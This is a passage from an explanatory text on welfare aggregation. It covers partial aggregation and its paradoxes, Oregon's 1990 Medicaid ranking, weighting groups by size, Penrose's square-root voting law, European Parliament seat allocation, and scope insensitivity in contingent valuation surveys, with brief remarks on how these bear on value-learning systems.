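3. Add up the claims that remain, and choose the option with the largest total.

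Philosophers also call this the Relevance View. In Mann's (2026) example, no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death, because a headache is irrelevant to a death.

In the relief fund example, suppose Programme L now gives 100 million people 0.01 units each, while Programme S still gives 400,000 people two units each. L still has the larger total, at 1,000,000 units to 800,000. But each person in the small communities would gain 200 times as much as anyone helped by L. If 0.01 is too little to be relevant to 2, L's total falls to zero and the fund should choose S.

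The principle includes no threshold below which a claim is too weak. The table uses one tenth of the strongest competing claim, purely for illustration, and measures claims by gains alone.

| People helped by L | Gain for each | Share of S's gain of 2 | Larger sum | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1/2 | L | L |
| 5 million | 0.2 | 1/10 | L | L |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 1/20 | L | S |
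| 100 million | 0.01 | 1/200 | L | S |

In the original example, partial aggregation therefore gives the same answer as the sum, though S can win there too if being worse off also strengthens a claim, as Voorhoeve holds. The weight given to L's beneficiaries also drops sharply just below the line, from a million units at 0.2 units each to nothing at 0.199.

Voorhoeve justifies drawing a line somewhere by appealing to what one person could ask of another. Someone may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, so losing a leg is relevant when weighed against losing a life. A headache is not relevant, because it would be wrong to refuse to endure one to save a stranger's life. Taurek similarly wrote that when the difference in losses is great enough, even the person with the smaller loss should prefer to bear it. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015),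 Voorhoeve instead ties relevance to sympathy, and he reports a survey in which a substantial majority shared intuitions of both kinds.

This explains well why one viewer shouldn't insist on watching the match while Jones suffers. It explains less well why ten million viewers may not insist together, since a supporter of full aggregation already agrees that each of them should give way if they were alone. (Whether people's intuitions about ten million of anything are reliable is also in doubt.)

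### Chains and added claims

Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian philosopher, argued in 1997 that a chain of reasonable judgements leads from deaths to headaches. Suppose a rescuer can choose only one of these options, and the line is again a tenth:

| Option | People spared | Loss spared for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| C | 9 | 25 | 225 |
| D | 27 | 12.5 | 337.5 |
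| E | 81 | 6.25 | 506.25 |

When the options are compared two at a time, B beats A, C beats B, D beats C and E beats D, because each loss is half the one before and so is relevant to it. But A beats E, because a loss of 6.25 is less than a tenth of a loss of 100 and so isn't relevant to it. If "better than" is transitive, these verdicts can't all be about which outcome is better. Norcross accepts transitivity and concludes that enough headaches are worse than a death.

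One reply, associated with the philosopher Larry Temkin, is that "better than" isn't always transitive. Another is that partial aggregation is a theory of what to choose and doesn't rank outcomes at all. On this second view, when all five options are available, the losses of 6.25 are too small to count against the competing loss of 100, so the rescuer should choose D. But if A becomes impossible, the strongest loss competing with E is 50, so the losses of 6.25 become relevant and the rescuer should switch to E. Removing an option that the rescuer would have rejected anyway has changed the right choice. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, reviews views about which outcomes are worse and views only about what is permissible, and finds neither kind adequate.

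Cycles like this also limit how well fixed scores can fit human judgements. If evaluators compared the five options in pairs using this principle, A would need a lower score than B, B than C, C than D, D than E, and E than A. A reward model could reproduce all their choices only if its score for an option varied with the alternatives.

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a fixed threshold in place of the comparison. This removes the cycle because a claim's status no longer depends on which claims it competes with. But one claim just above the threshold then outweighs any number of claims just below it, even when the difference is barely noticeable.

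Patrick Tomlin raises a different problem, which is that the principle is ambiguous when people on the same side have claims of very different strength. Suppose the rescuer can help either five people who would each lose 40 or a hundred who would each lose 5. Five is an eighth of 40, so all the claims count and the hundred win by 500 to 200. Now suppose more people join.

If each claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side, adding to each group one person who would lose 100 reverses the decision. The losses of 5 no longer count because they now compete with a loss of 100, and the first group wins by 300 to 100. If each claim instead has to be relevant to the strongest claim on either side, adding such a person to the second group alone reverses the decision. Their loss of 100 makes the losses of 5 in their own group irrelevant, so the first group wins by 200 to 100.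 The newcomer gets no help because they joined the second group, which was winning until then.

In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) defends the principle against Tomlin. The second reading looks hopeless, but a natural reply for a supporter of the first is to cancel equal claims before comparing the rest. The two newcomers then balance each other, the original dispute remains, and the second group wins as before. This works less well if the newcomers would lose 100 and 99, because their claims are no longer equal. The supporter must then let nearly equal claims cancel too, and specify how close they have to be.

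### Small risks of large losses

Suppose a city of 100 million people can put a headache remedy in its water. Nobody can opt out, and each person has a one in 100 million chance of dying from it. Almost anyone could reasonably accept this risk, since people take larger ones when they drive to a pharmacy. On average, though, one resident will die, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

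If the city discounts each person's possible loss by its probability before comparing claims, everyone gains in expectation and nobody has an objection. If it compares the losses people would actually suffer, it probably has to weigh a death against 100 million headaches, and partial aggregation rules out the remedy. The same reasoning would rule out many ordinary activities, including most road traffic. Discounting first avoids this, but the verdict then depends on what the city knows. If it learned that the remedy would kill Ada and harm nobody else, it would have to leave the water untreated, even though the expected number of deaths would still be one.

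Horton argued in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that no partially aggregative view can deal adequately with risk, and that the only plausible response is to aggregate without restriction. The relief fund could face the same difficulty. Suppose a storm will hit 400,000 of 100.4 million people, and nobody knows which. Preparing for the storm would give those it hits two units each, and the alternative would give everyone else 0.01. Each person's expected gain is about 0.008 from preparing and 0.010 from the alternative, so everyone has reason to prefer the alternative. But once the storm's path is known, partial aggregation favours helping the 400,000.

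A defender can accept this change. Before anyone knows the path, the conflict is between each person's own possible futures, and afterwards it is between different people. This seems the better of the two answers, because the other forbids risks that everyone wants to take. But it means that a fund could reverse a decision after learning who the victims would be, even if it learned nothing new about their number or their losses.

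### The two tyrannies

These difficulties don't arise only from the details of Voorhoeve's principle. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that a ranking of outcomes has very little room between adding everything and maximin. Their result concerns rankings that are transitive and meet these conditions:

- If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, it is the better outcome.
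- Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making them change places, doesn't make the outcome worse.
- If one outcome is better than another, it is still better when both populations are copied any number of times. (This is replication invariance.)
- A tiny gain to each of any number of well-off people never justifies a much larger loss to one of the worst off.

A ranking with all these properties must give full priority to the worst off, even when a tiny gain to them means large losses for any number of well-off people.

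An example shows how the conditions produce this result. One badly off person is at level 4 and 250 well-off people are at 9. A reform would lower the first person to 3.999 and raise the others to 10. Most people would surely approve of it.

If we copy this society 100,000 times, there are 100,000 people at 3.999 and 25 million at 10 after the reform. We take 0.01 from each well-off person and give one unit to one badly off person. The fourth condition implies that this is an improvement, no matter how many people lose 0.01. We then spread the extra unit evenly over all 100,000 badly off people, so that each gains 0.00001. The second condition implies that this does not make the outcome worse. After 100 rounds of these two steps, the well-off are back at 9 and the badly off are back at 4, as they were before the reform. Since every round was an improvement, the situation before the reform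 is better than the one after it. By replication invariance, the same is true of the original society of 251 people, so the reform was wrong.

The plain sum and the priority view avoid the problem by dropping the fourth condition, but they accept that enough tiny gains can justify a large loss, which is the tyranny of aggregation. Maximin keeps the condition and rejects the reform, which is the tyranny of non-aggregation. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, explore whether a theory can give the worse off some priority without making it absolute.

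Partial aggregation favors the reform, because a loss of 0.001 is irrelevant to a gain of 1, and it also satisfies the fourth condition. The chain must therefore break elsewhere, and it breaks at the step that spreads out the extra unit. There, one person would give up almost a whole unit so that 99,999 others could each gain 0.00001, which is far too little to be relevant. Yet each separate transfer of 0.00001 would be acceptable on its own. Partial aggregation can rule out the whole redistribution while allowing every transfer only if it doesn't rank outcomes transitively. This is a serious drawback, but defenders who treat the view as a theory of choice have already accepted it.

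### Oregon's 1990 list

Oregon tried ranking health services by a formula close to full aggregation. A 1989 law created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state planned to cover more people by paying for fewer services. When the first draft came out in May 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that supporters expected the plan to add about 77,000 uninsured people to the programme, while poor women and children already in it would lose some benefits.

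To measure benefits, Oregon surveyed its residents by telephone. In 1,001 completed interviews, people rated 23 health problems and six limits on daily life from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). Oregon had adapted an older Californian scale, on which a group of problems that includes crooked teeth takes 0.17 off the value of a year, where a healthy year counts as 1. Freeing six people from such a problem for a year therefore counts for slightly more than giving one person a year of healthy life.

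The commission combined benefits like these with costs and ranked treatments by cost per unit of benefit. With a fixed budget, funding treatments in this order approximately maximises the total benefit. In an invented example, an operation costs $5,000 and gives one person 20 healthy years, while a minor treatment costs $50 and gives half a healthy year. The minor treatment ranks higher because $5,000 would buy 100 minor treatments, which would give 50 healthy years in total.

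DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on Oregon's programme, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list ranked cheap and very effective treatments for unimportant conditions, such as misaligned teeth from thumb-sucking, above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. They say the list clashed with the judgement of every commissioner. Popular accounts often give a different dental example, that Oregon ranked tooth-capping above surgery for appendicitis.

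The commission dropped the formula. In its 1991 report, *Prioritization of Health Services*, it sorted services into ranked categories (DiPrete and Coffman list 17), then ordered them by net benefit within each category. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and bring full recovery came first, and those that bring little or no improvement came last. Commissioners then moved some items by hand. Much like Liao and Lim's threshold, the categories generally keep many small benefits from adding up to move a low-category service above one that saves lives.

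The 1990 list was a poor test of full aggregation. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared it with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, so the two orderings were almost unrelated. The correlation for the revised 1991 list was 0.39. Some of the rankings that shocked people may therefore have come from bad data. But the commissioners also objected on principle. DiPrete and Coffman write that the formula could measure the cost of curing a condition but not the importance of treating it at all, and better data would not have fixed that limitation.

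### Small stakes and small groups

Partial aggregation protects people with a lot to lose, whatever the size of their group. Like the priority view and maximin, it would give the same verdict if the 200 communities merged into one province. And if the 100 million people who stand to gain 0.01 units each lived in 50,000 villages of 2,000, partial aggregation would still favor S, at the expense of these small groups.

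A small group whose members have little at stake can do worse than under a plain sum of benefits, because their claims are not counted. If its members have as much at stake as everyone else, all the claims are relevant and the larger group wins. So 3,000 speakers of a minority language who would each gain two units from one clinic lose to three million people who would each gain two units from another. Taurek would toss a coin between the two clinics, which gives the 3,000 an even chance, but he would do the same if there were only one speaker.

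## Weighting groups instead of people

None of the rules so far helps a small group because it is small. A decision-maker who wants to do this must give weight to groups as well as to people. One simple method is to multiply each group's average gain by its size raised to some power a, and add up the results. A group of n people whose average gain is g then contributes

n^a × g.

If a is 1, this is the group's total gain, so every person counts equally, as in the plain sum. If a is 0, every group counts equally whatever its size, much as each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. If a is ½, a group must be four times as large to count for twice as much.

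Programme L helps two groups of 500,000 people by one unit each, so it scores 2 × 500,000^a. Programme S helps 200 groups of 2,000 people by two units each, so it scores 400 × 2,000^a. L wins if

2 × 500,000^a > 400 × 2,000^a.

Dividing both sides by 2 × 2,000^a gives 250^a > 200, and taking logarithms gives a > ln 200 / ln 250, which is about 0.96.

| Power a | Score of L | Score of S | Winner |
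|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | L |
| 0.9 | 269,200 | 374,100 | S |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 17,889 | S |
| 0 | 2 | 400 | S |

Even a slight discount for size changes the result, because the large groups are 250 times as big as the small ones and L led in total welfare by only five to four.

These weights do not depend on how well off anyone is. When the large groups and the small communities swapped starting levels, the priority view, Nash welfare and maximin all switched to L. The square-root rule still favours S, even though people in the small communities are now better off. It treats one unit of welfare for someone in a community of 2,000 as worth almost 16 units for someone in a group of 500,000, which needs a justification.

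### Why the total depends on the boundaries

The scores also depend on how people are divided into groups. If the 200 communities merged into one province of 400,000 people, S would score only 1,265 under the square-root rule and lose to L. If instead the people in L's two large groups registered as 500 communities of 2,000, L would score 22,361 and beat S. In both cases, the same people would receive the same gains. Partition dependence is a change in a total valuation caused only by dividing the same people into groups differently.

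Only weights proportional to size avoid it. Let f(n) be the value of a one-unit gain for each member of a group of n people. If dividing a group must never change the total, then for any sizes m and n,

f(m + n) = f(m) + f(n).

Setting both sizes to 1 gives f(2) = 2f(1). Adding one more person gives f(3) = f(2) + f(1) = 3f(1), and continuing in this way gives f(n) = n × f(1) for every n. So f is proportional to size. (Researchers can put a similar test to people in surveys, by checking whether the values they give to the parts add up to the value they give to the whole.)

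Dividing the same people into different groups can greatly change the total value of their gains. Suppose a million people gain one unit each, and the value of a group's gain is the natural logarithm of its size. If they form two groups of 500,000, the total is 2 × ln 500,000, or about 26.2. If they form 200 groups of 5,000, the total is 200 × ln 5,000, or about 1,703. If each person forms a separate group, the total is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

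Under the power rule, dividing a group into k equal parts multiplies its score by k^(1−a). At a = ½, a region that splits into 100 equal districts gets ten times its original weight. Anyone who controls the list of groups can therefore influence the result, and leaders who know the rule have a reason to split their groups on paper. If a is above 1, they have a reason to merge them instead. Voters can also gain from reorganising. The statistician Andrew Gelman has modelled voters who agree to cast all their votes the way most of their coalition wants. In a simple version of the model, a coalition benefits its members most when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 people in an electorate of a million. He describes voters continually forming and disbanding coalitions to keep their power.

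A defender of group weights can accept that the result depends on how people are divided into groups, if the boundaries mean something. Countries, for example, have governments and laws, and they rarely split just to gain votes. But the relief adviser's designers would need a reason for counting villages instead of districts or provinces, other than getting the answer they wanted. If a value-learning system found its groups by clustering evaluators with similar answers, an engineer could change its recommendations by raising the number of clusters from ten to fifty, without collecting any new judgements.

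### People who belong to several groups

Even if everyone agreed on the village boundaries, Ada would still belong to other groups. She might live in a village of 2,000, speak a language with 500,000 speakers and belong to a religious minority. Under the square-root rule, her gain counts almost 16 times as much if the fund groups people by village as it does if it groups them by language.

The fund could count her in every listed group she belongs to, but her gain would then enter the total several times, and people in more listed groups would count for more. Dividing her gain equally among those groups would stop the double counting, but the weight of her gain would still depend on which groups were listed.

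A third method is to treat each combination of memberships as its own group, such as elderly women in one village who speak one language. These groups shrink quickly as the list of characteristics grows. Thirty yes-or-no characteristics allow more than a billion combinations, so in a population of a million, nearly everyone could have a unique combination. One raised to any power is still one, so the power rule would then count each person equally, as the plain sum does. A designer who wants to keep the group weights therefore has to limit the list of characteristics and justify the limit.

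### Penrose's square-root law

The best-known argument for square-root weights concerns votes. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, considered how to weight countries in a world assembly where each delegate casts all of their country's weight for whatever the majority of its citizens voted for. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) recounts that Penrose thought weights proportional to population, despite looking fair, ignored the "elementary statistics of majority voting".

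Suppose each citizen votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else. A citizen's vote decides the national result only if the other votes are evenly split. With n voters, the probability of an even split is about 0.8/√n, or one in 1,250 for a country of a million voters and one in 2,500 for a country of four million. The larger country has four times as many voters, but each is half as likely to decide the national result. For everyone to have the same influence on the assembly, the larger country's delegate should decide the assembly's result twice as often. If there are many countries and none dominates, giving that delegate twice the weight roughly achieves this.

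When only a few countries vote, their weights can be a poor guide to their power. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example in which four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three form a majority, so those three have equal power, and the fourth can never affect the outcome.

Gelman and colleagues mainly object to the assumption that people vote independently. If people voted like coin flips, random differences would cancel out in large electorates, and the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5). In state-level results of US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, they found that the best-fitting power was −0.16. The powers for elections to American legislatures and national elections in Europe were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. Voters in one place hear the same news and live in the same economy,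 so their opinions move together.

They then took the presidential votes by congressional district, removed the national swings and shuffled the districts at random among the states. This destroyed the regional patterns, and the best-fitting power became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's model predicts. His mathematics was therefore right, but real voters don't satisfy his assumption. If the percentage margin doesn't depend on size, a citizen's chance of being decisive within their own group is proportional to 1/n, and weights proportional to population give citizens equal influence. Gelman and colleagues conclude that such weights are "basically fair".

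Penrose's argument is about equalizing voting power, which can be a good aim for an assembly. It doesn't show that a benefit to someone in a small country is worth more than the same benefit to someone in a large one. The households that the relief fund helps don't vote on its grants, so the argument gives the fund no reason to weight each group by the square root of its size.

### What a delegate's vote says about welfare

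Square-root weights can also result from maximising total welfare. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) finds that, when an assembly sees only each delegate's vote, total welfare is maximised by giving each country a weight equal to the expected net support behind its vote. If 62% of ten million people favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, the net support is 24%, or 2.4 million people. Weights also rise with how strongly people care, though the paper sets this aside when it derives weights from population alone.

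They give an example with five people who vote independently, one in each of two countries and three in a third. Each person gains one unit when their side wins and loses one when it doesn't. If weights are proportional to population, the third country has a weight of 3 and decides every vote, even when only two of its citizens favor a side and the other three people oppose it. The best weight for it is 1.5, which in effect gives each country one vote. This raises expected total welfare from 1.5 to 1.75.

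One model treats larger countries as made up of blocs of people, such as farmers or union members, who agree among themselves but are independent of other blocs. If blocs are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, opposing blocs partly cancel out, and the best weights grow roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocs, the best weights are proportional to population. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reports the same two extremes, with square-root weights for independent voters and proportional weights for countries whose citizens all agree.

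Barberà and Jackson found that the square-root-like weights explained 96% of the variation in the voting weights that European Union governments agreed in the Nice Treaty of 2000, while weights proportional to population explained 81%. The EU's draft constitution of 2003 used proportional weights. Which is better depends on how opinion divides within countries. Barberà and Jackson suspect that the actual pattern is somewhere between the one that favors square-root-like weights and the one that favors proportional weights, since small countries probably have fewer blocs than large ones but more than one.

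This reason concerns welfare, but it applies only because a delegate's vote doesn't show how many citizens disagree. In the two-programme example, we know that everyone in the large groups gains one unit from L, so each group's net gain is 500,000, and Barberà and Jackson's method would give it exactly that weight. Their argument for square roots could apply to a panel with one spokesperson per village, but if the panel had every villager's answer, it could add them up.

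### Seats in the European Parliament

The European Parliament allocates seats by degressive proportionality, a compromise between counting people and counting countries. As the European Council (2023) defines it, a larger country is entitled to more seats, but each of its members represents more citizens. Any power rule with an exponent a between 0 and 1 has both properties before rounding. The EU treaty sets a minimum of six seats per country and a maximum of 96. The European Council fixed the total at 720 for the 2024–2029 term.

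Germany has 96 seats for about 84 million people, and Malta has six for a little over half a million, so a resident of Malta has almost ten times as much representation. A power rule would need an a of about 0.55 to give both countries their actual seats. That rule would give the Netherlands about 41 seats, but it has 31, so no single power describes the allocation. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2011), in *Mathematical aspects of degressive proportionality*, compare several families of formulas and find that the treaty's limits leave the formulas little room to differ.

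Committee amendments in Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* describe a formula under discussion that is very close to the rule in this section. This "Power compromise" gives every country the same number of base seats, then adds seats according to its population raised to a power. The European Council asked Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026. In October 2025, Parliament was still calling for progress on one in *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations*.

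One reasonable argument for the minimum is that small countries need a voice. Under strict proportionality Malta would get less than one seat, and one member could hardly speak for both its government and its opposition. Six members out of 720 have little power, but they can tell the others things about Malta that no other member knows. Penrose's argument applies less well here, because members from the same country sit in different parties and often vote against each other.

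The allocation also depends on how countries are divided. If Germany's 16 federal states each joined the Union separately, the minimum alone would give them 96 seats in total, the most Germany can have now, and the larger states would be due more. This is unlikely to matter in practice, since nobody expects Germany to break up to gain seats. The problem would be more serious for a relief fund whose districts could apply separately.

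### Permanent minorities

A group that loses almost every vote has a stronger complaint than a group that loses only one, which is treated no worse than any other losing side. In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) turn this into an argument about welfare by assuming that each further win matters less to a person who already wins often, just as an extra dollar matters less to someone rich.

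Suppose a union has one country of five million people and four of one million each. Everyone within a country agrees, and each country supports or opposes any proposal with equal probability, independently of the others. Under proportional weights, the large country has five votes out of nine, so its citizens always get the outcome they want, and the others get theirs half the time, by chance. If the large country instead has three votes out of seven, it loses only when all four small countries disagree with it, which happens one time in 16. Its citizens then get the outcome they want about 94% of the time, and the others about 56%.

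The average number of people on the winning side falls from 7 million to 6.94 million, so proportional weights still do better on a plain count. But if the value of winning rises with, say, the square root of how often someone wins, the total value goes up from about 7.83 million to 7.84 million. A more sharply curved function would make this very small improvement larger.

The result depends on the small countries not siding together too often. If they always agreed with each other and disagreed with the large country, the new weights would let them win every vote, and a majority of five million people would always lose. For a very small minority, extra weight may not help. If 3% of voters always disagreed with everyone else, they would still lose every vote with triple the weight. A veto or self-government on matters that mainly concern them would protect them much better.

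Individuals who keep losing also have the complaint that Koriyama and colleagues describe. Koriyama and colleagues apply weights to groups because countries vote as blocs. People the relief fund has passed over year after year will often be worse off as a result, and the priority view takes that into account without any list of groups.

### Languages, cultures and species

Some people think a group can matter beyond what it does for its members. When the last speaker of a language dies, the world loses a grammar, a set of stories and a way of describing things, and many people regret this even if the speaker's grandchildren live comfortably speaking another language. The loss of a culture or a species can seem bad in the same way. This reason for giving weight to groups rests on values other than welfare or voting power.

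It doesn't support power weights, though, because they multiply the value of every gain in a small group, including gains that leave the language no safer. If 2,000 people get more grain and their children still grow up speaking something else, the language has gained nothing. A clearer method is to add up people's welfare equally and then add a separate value for each language that survives because of the programme. Suppose each of the 200 small communities has its own language, and that all 200 languages will die out unless the fund chooses S. If v is the value of saving one language, S is now better when

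800,000 + 200v > 1,000,000,

so when v is more than 1,000 units. The fund can then argue about whether a language is worth one unit of welfare to 1,000 people, which is a difficult question but at least the right one. (Patients with a rare disease are a different case, since nobody wants the group to survive as a group.)

Philosophers who think only welfare matters will set v at zero. They can still care about languages for the sake of the people who speak them, their descendants, and anyone else who would enjoy or learn from them. Those benefits belong in the sum of welfare, so including them in v as well would count them twice.

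The separate value also depends on where the boundaries between groups are drawn. After Yugoslavia broke up, its successor states gave official status to Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, which many linguists regard as varieties of one language. Counting four languages instead of one would multiply the value by four, even though nobody's speech had changed. A better measure would reflect how much each language adds to the others. Conservation biologists have similar measures, which score a set of species by how much evolutionary history it covers. Reclassifying one species as two nearly identical ones barely changes the score.

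## How human valuations respond to numbers

Economists often estimate the value of something like the survival of a species by asking people what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes it as a survey method for estimating the value people place on goods simply because those goods exist. A respondent might read about a threatened wetland and then report how much extra tax they would accept to protect it. If the average household would pay $20 and the country has 100 million households, the wetland's estimated value is $2 billion.

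A value-learning system could learn from answers like these, so it matters how much the answers change with the numbers in the question. If people would pay hardly more for ten wetlands than for one, a system trained on their answers will assign little value to saving the other nine.

### The oil-pond birds

The best-known evidence comes from research that Exxon commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon expected the government to use contingent valuation to estimate the damages, so it hired a team of economists to test whether the method works. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues published the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992).

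The team chose a problem that had nothing to do with the spill. Migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and a proposed regulation would require covers over the ponds. In two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, 1,205 adults filled in a questionnaire about it. Some read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, others read 20,000, and others 200,000. Each person saw only one of these figures and wrote down the most they would be willing to pay. After the team removed unusable answers, the results were as follows:

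| Bird deaths prevented each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The mean payment was 10% higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Answers varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance, and the team calculated that the samples would need to be at least twice as large for differences of the size they estimated to be statistically significant. The study therefore can't rule out a small rise. But if payments had risen in proportion to the number of birds, the mean for 200,000 would have been about $8,000.

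William Desvousges wrote in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In a companion experiment about oil spills, respondents who named their own figure offered slightly more for a programme that dealt only with small spills than for one that dealt with both small and large spills. The form of the question also mattered a great deal. Only 3% of people who named their own figure offered $1,000 or more, but 34% of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes.

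### Scope tests and adding-up tests

Economists call the bird study a scope test. A survey passes if willingness to pay rises with the amount of the good. In an external test, like this one, different people see different amounts. In an internal test, the same person values several amounts and can keep the answers consistent. Kevin Boyle, a member of the bird study's team, has pointed out that external tests are harder for people than shopping, because shoppers can usually see the large and small packets side by side.

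Passing a scope test doesn't prove much, since a one-dollar rise in the amount people would pay is enough if the sample is large. Adding-up tests are stricter, because they check whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a package add up to what they would pay for the whole. In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman argued that surveys need to pass such tests because no market price exists to check the results against, and they knew of no survey that had passed.

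Suppose someone would pay $30 to clean up either of two lakes, but only $20 for the second once the first is clean and the $30 is spent. Cleaning both lakes is worth $50 to this person, but asking about each lake separately would give a total of $60. A fair test of whether the parts add up to the whole should therefore measure what the person would pay for the second lake after paying for the first and seeing it cleaned.

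In 2015, Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran a test of this kind on a survey about a package of water-quality improvements, and the survey failed. Whitehead (2017), an economist who defends contingent valuation, replied that they had not followed the theory the test depends on, and that a correct reading of their data supports the method. He published a version of this criticism in 2020, and they responded by listing 12 mistakes in it.

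### Why the number might not matter

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed two explanations for answers like those about the birds. In 1992, he and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that respondents are buying moral satisfaction, and that giving $25 to a good cause feels about equally good whatever the size of the cause. In 1999, with Ilana Ritov and David Schkade, he suggested that people judge by a prototype. The question brings to mind a single exhausted bird, soaked in oil and unable to escape, and people choose an amount that matches how they feel about it. They picture one bird whether the question is about 2,000 or 200,000.

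Defenders of contingent valuation answer that flat responses can be reasonable. The bird questionnaires also expressed the deaths as shares of all the waterfowl on the migration route, and even the largest share was only about 2%. Someone who cares about the survival of the flocks rather than the number of individual birds could sensibly regard all three problems as minor. People also have limited budgets and other causes to support, and they may not give their full attention to a form they fill out in a shopping mall.

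The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of economists whether courts could rely on such surveys. Kenneth Arrow, whose voting theorem appeared earlier, chaired it with Robert Solow. The panel reported in 1993 that contingent valuation could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court if researchers met demanding standards. It recommended in-person interviews and a yes-or-no vote on a specific tax. As Chapman, Bishop and colleagues recall in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), the panel also listed faults that would make a survey "unreliable", including inadequate responsiveness to scope.

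The panel did not say how much responsiveness is adequate. Its members later explained that they had meant a plausible amount, which is a matter of judgement. Smith and Osborne (1996) showed in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?* that whether estimates pass the test depends heavily on what researchers assume about willingness to pay.

After reviewing two decades of research, Jerry Hausman (2012) still called the method hopeless and considered scope one of its most intractable problems. He thinks respondents often have no stable preferences about such goods and make up their answers on the spot. As the OECD notes in its account of the dispute, he would rather have experts set the values. That would avoid invented answers but replace the public's values with the experts'.

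### How many studies pass

The economist Richard Carson, who had worked on the State of Alaska's survey of the Exxon Valdez damage, reviewed the evidence in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. Of 22 studies that had tested for sensitivity to scope, only four failed the test outright, and two gave mixed results. By his account, the famous bird study was not typical.

A larger review is less favourable. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, examined 111 studies of goods that people value at least partly for their existence. By their count, 54% of the studies failed. The failure rate rose from 49% for 1987–2001 to 59% for 2001–2016, so better survey methods don't seem to have solved the problem. Whitehead and other defenders would add that the review excluded internal tests, which are easier to pass, and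 that the book containing it drew on research funded by BP. Oil companies and governments have paid for much of the work on both sides.

The size of the response is more informative than the number of passes. Economists measure it by the scope elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in willingness to pay when the amount of the good rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, willingness to pay rises in proportion to the amount. If it is 0.5, ten times as much of the good multiplies willingness to pay by about 3.2, and if it is 0.1, by only about 1.3. Burrows and colleagues could calculate an elasticity for 21 studies. It was below 0.2 in 12 of them (below 0.1 in nine) and above 0.5 in only three. The means in the bird study imply an elasticity of about 0.02.

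Some failures to find a response to scope may reflect imprecise measurement rather than insensitive people. A yes-or-no vote on one tax, the format NOAA's panel recommended, shows only whether a person would pay more or less than that amount. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) argue that this limited information can make estimates imprecise and unreliable. Imprecise estimates make a real response to scope harder to detect.

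Even a well-designed survey can produce both a pass and a failure. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, reprint results from a survey of households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. (They mainly use the survey to test language models.) The households voted on taxes that would improve water quality in the area around their home, in a distant area of the same size, or in a whole region about 25 times as large that included their home. Their average willingness to pay per year was:

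| Improvement | Home area | Distant area | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring all water up to a moderate standard | $217 | $95 | $207 |
| Bring all water up to a high standard | $492 | $225 | $463 |

People seem to have responded to how good the water would be and mostly ignored how much of it there was. They would pay $207 for the moderate standard across the region and more than twice that for the high standard, which includes everything the moderate one does. But they would pay no more for the whole region than for the part of it around their home, though this comparison is approximate because home areas vary in size. Limited budgets can hardly explain this, because the same households would pay much more for the high standard. People also care about water farther from home, since they would pay $95 to improve one distant area on its own.

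### Saving the same number of lives

The argument that the 200,000th duck matters less than the first is harder to make about people. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) argue that the value of saving a given number of lives should not depend on how many other people remain in danger. They ran three experiments to test whether people's valuations do depend on this.

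In the first study, 54 students imagined being officials of a small, developing country choosing between programmes of similar cost. Two would each provide clean water that saved 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a roads programme and a jobs programme, but never with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one, and 42% had no preference.

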